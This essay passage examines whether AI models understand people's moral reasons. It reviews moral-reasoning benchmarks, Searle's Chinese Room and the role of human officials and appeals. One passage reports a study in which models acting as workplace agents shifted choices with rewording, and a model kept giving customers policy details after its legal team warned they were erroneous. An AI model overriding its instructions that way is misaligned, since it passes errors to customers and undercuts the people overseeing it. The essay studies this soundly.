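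Linear models can still be useful. A fair rule doesn't have to copy how anyone thinks, and the cooperative's points system isn't meant to. If people inspect a simple formula, see where it departs from their views and adopt it anyway, they have authorized it. But the formula doesn't understand them just because it usually gives the answer they would have given.

### Tests that go beyond the verdict

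Unlike a scoring formula, a leading language model can give reasons why waiting time should count, answer an objection, and say how its answer would change if the patient had turned down an earlier kidney. It therefore does well on the parts of Hills's account that involve following and giving explanations. It is harder to tell whether its decisions depend on the reasons it gives.

In a 2026 Nature paper, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, the underlying capacity that would explain those answers. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, current tests don't prove competence. Haas and her colleagues argue that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", for example when deciding whether to let a model allocate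 organs.

Most tests have measured performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* reviewed 69 papers published from 2020 to 2025, and all but one scored the models' verdicts. About half required a justification, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Only one gave models a raw stream of events and left them to find what was morally relevant. In the rest, somebody had already picked out the important facts. Picking them out is often the hardest part of the work for an official reading a muddled letter.

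Newer tests look at separate parts of moral reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a coherent judgement and notice missing information. *MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's analysis of a dilemma against a list of points that a philosopher thought a good analysis should cover. Strong models covered roughly 60 to 75 per cent of them, which seemed poor.

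Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test was unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models essays. When three leading models wrote lists, they captured 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the original points were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. Rewriting those points raised the models' average score on the essays from 71 to 89 per cent.

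This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations might matter. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because four far smaller models captured 81 to 86 per cent of the points when they wrote lists, almost as many as the leading models. Listing what could be relevant is apparently easy, but a person facing a decision needs the system to identify what matters most in their case. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

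Models' stated reasons can also differ from people's when the verdicts match. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to people and models. Three leading models agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89 per cent of them. For part of the test, annotators also chose from ten moral principles, such as harm, respect and keeping promises, to explain why an action was wrong. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles both sides chose, divided by the number that either chose:

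| Who is compared | Average overlap in principles |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 |
| Two leading models | 0.69 |

If one annotator picks harm and respect and another picks respect and justice, the overlap is one out of three, or 0.33. The models' reasons differed from people's only slightly more than people's reasons differed from one another's. The leading models were strikingly alike. A city that replaced 50 caseworkers with one model would lose much of the variety in how caseworkers see a case, even if the model's verdicts matched the majority's. Machidon and colleagues add that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer.

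### When the wording decides

The last part of Hills's account concerns new cases, where the results are weaker. A system that responds to reasons should give the same verdict when only the wording changes, but may give a different one when the facts change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models this way, as agents in three workplace dilemmas. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer wants a direct answer about data policy, but the agent's instructions favour sending a link.

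The researchers worded each dilemma in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma.

Dilemmas with two defensible answers can fairly test whether wording affects a model's choices, even though people also waver on close calls. A model with no preference between the answers would pick each about half the time under every wording, so a model that almost always acts under one wording and almost never under another is responding to the wording.

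Libert and colleagues also added facts that settled each dilemma, so that everyone involved wanted the same outcome and the rules allowed it. In the data-policy case, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had shown a firm and consistent preference for openness, it chose the right action about 72 per cent of the time across the settled versions. It sometimes kept giving customers the details even after the legal team had warned that they contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Openness usually matters because it helps the customer, but giving these details no longer did.

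The models' behaviour mostly moved in one direction as the stakes rose, as it should, and four of them handled the chemical leak almost perfectly. Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three dilemmas are too few to support such a broad claim, and without a human comparison we don't know how much better people would do. But the results do show that a model's sensible answer to one version of a case is weak evidence that it will answer the next version sensibly. Newer models may well be more consistent, and anyone planning to use one can repeat the test with the cases it will face.

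### The Chinese Room

Even if a later model passed all of these tests, people would still disagree about whether it understood anyone. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and sends back other characters. His answers read like a fluent speaker's, though he doesn't understand the questions or the answers.

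Searle's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A computer program works by manipulating symbols according to their form.
2. Understanding requires grasping what symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough to grasp what they mean, as the man in the room shows.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Ajmani and colleagues summarise Searle's conclusion as saying that a machine could never reach a human's state of understanding. Searle's own claim was narrower. He regarded the brain as a kind of machine, and denied only that running the right program was enough for understanding.

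Critics have mostly attacked the third step. According to the systems reply, the man is part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this begs the question, because a man running an enormous program in his head might support a second mind whose understanding he doesn't share. They seem right that his ignorance alone can't rule out a second mind, though it doesn't show that one exists either.

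According to the robot reply, symbols alone lack meaning but could gain it if cameras and limbs linked them to the world. A system that had fetched water and seen people drink would have more than shapes to work with. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols. Another reply involves a program that copies every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the speaker's brain produces understanding, it is hard to see why an exact working copy would not. Searle compared the copy to water pipes laid out like the brain's connections and thought it obvious that the pipes would understand nothing, though many of his critics do not find this obvious.

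Finally, people credit one another with understanding because of what they say and do, so it may seem inconsistent to deny it to a machine that behaves the same way. Searle thought this argument confused the evidence for understanding with understanding itself.

Test scores can't settle this dispute, because Searle stipulated that the room's answers were perfect. Looking inside a model doesn't settle it either. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that simple detectors can find separate but related patterns inside language models for themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. When a model processes a dilemma, its internal state partly combines the patterns for the two conflicting themes. This counts against the idea that models track only surface wording. But someone who accepts Searle's argument can say these patterns are just more symbols, and a pattern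 for fairness may be present without determining the model's verdict.

### Is sensitivity to reasons enough?

On another view, a system understands a moral matter if it responds to the reasons reliably enough. It must notice the facts that count, ignore those that don't, apply the reasons to new cases and give an explanation that matches what actually produced its response. Hills's account fits this view well, because it defines understanding by what someone can do. The whole room could then have moral understanding if it had all the abilities on her list, whatever the man inside lacks.

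This view makes the question testable, and by its standard current models have part of what understanding requires. They can usually name the relevant reasons, but they don't apply them reliably enough when the wording or the situation changes. The view also explains why a fitted preference model falls short even when it predicts 90 per cent of someone's choices, since it can't follow an explanation or recognise that a new fact has made an old preference pointless.

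Many people will want more from a system than sensitivity to reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that moral competence in a strong sense would require motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which current models lack. The property company's model may understand why the applicant fears for her mother, and use that fact correctly, without caring what happens to either of them. For deciding whether a flat is close enough, understanding matters more than caring. But if she wants someone who shares her worry, or who would be ashamed of having treated her badly, a model that is only sensitive to reasons won't be enough.

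The three positions have different consequences for her:

| View | Would a system that handled reasons perfectly understand her? | What this means for her |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's | No, if running a program is all it does | Its decisions could still be accurate, but she should not take its words as a sign that anyone has grasped her situation |
| Sensitivity to reasons is enough | Yes | She can ask for evidence that it responds to the right facts in cases like hers |
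| Concern and responsibility are also needed | Only in part | She can rely on its analysis, but must look elsewhere for someone to answer for the decision |

On all three views, she has good reason to want the system tested, because its decisions can help or harm her even if she denies that it understands her.

### Participation, appeal and the human decision-maker

A system that understood people better would make some parts of participation easier. It could process 5,000 comments on a housing rule, detect that "near" means different things to carers and commuters, and generate an explanation for each group of what the other would lose from a change. The team would probably misread people less often and could spend less of its time with them working out what they meant.

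A model that understood people better would not reduce the need for people to decide. Even if it understood landlords and tenants perfectly, they would still want different rules, and its understanding would not settle how to divide the flats or who has the right to choose. People also work out what they think by taking part, as when four participants changed their opinions in a single interview with Keswani and colleagues. The property company's model already understood the applicant well. Her problem was the instruction to rank by income, which a more perceptive model would only carry out more skilfully.

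The cooperative has the opposite problem. Its members control the rule, but applying it won't reveal the lost form. They need someone who can recognise an exception, and a perceptive model could help by flagging applicants whose circumstances nobody considered when writing the rule. The members could then keep control of both the rule and any exceptions.

More accurate systems would make appeals rarer, but people would need them just as much when a mistake happened. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time still gets 500 out of 50,000 decisions wrong, and its average accuracy does not help the people affected. Many mistakes would also come from missing or false information, which a system could not correct, however much it understood, until someone supplied the facts.

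An appeals officer could adapt the tests above by submitting the same facts in different words and checking whether the decision changed. If the system's stated reason for refusing an applicant was that her mother lives too far away, the officer could change the application so that the mother lived next door, then resubmit it. If the system still refused, distance was probably not the real reason, or at least not the only one. Few human officials could be tested this way because they would remember their first answer, so automated decisions could in this respect be easier to challenge than human ones. The organisation would have to give the officer access to the system and the power to overturn its decision.

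The case for a human decision-maker depends more on which view of understanding is right. In the kidney interviews, 17 of the 20 participants wanted AI used cautiously and with significant human oversight, though 13 thought it could be useful. Some feared that it would lack empathy. One welcomed it because people could follow the computer's answer and "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". That would relieve whoever has to choose, but regret is also part of what makes officials reconsider hard cases. Keswani and colleagues interviewed members of the public, and patients might weigh these things differently.

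An official who merely approves the system's answers adds little. Hills's question about moral testimony applies here, because an official who takes an answer on trust may be right and still be unable to explain it to the applicant or see when it doesn't fit the case. To add more, officials must look at the reasons, have time to think about them and be free to disagree.

If a system proved more consistent than officials when the same case was worded differently, and better at unfamiliar cases, it would be hard to justify giving applicants worse decisions just so that a human made them. People who think responsibility requires a person could still insist that a named official answer for the outcome, hear appeals and be able to reverse it, but that official wouldn't need to make every decision. The applicant has a stronger claim to a human who must answer her when she objects than to one who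 makes the first decision.
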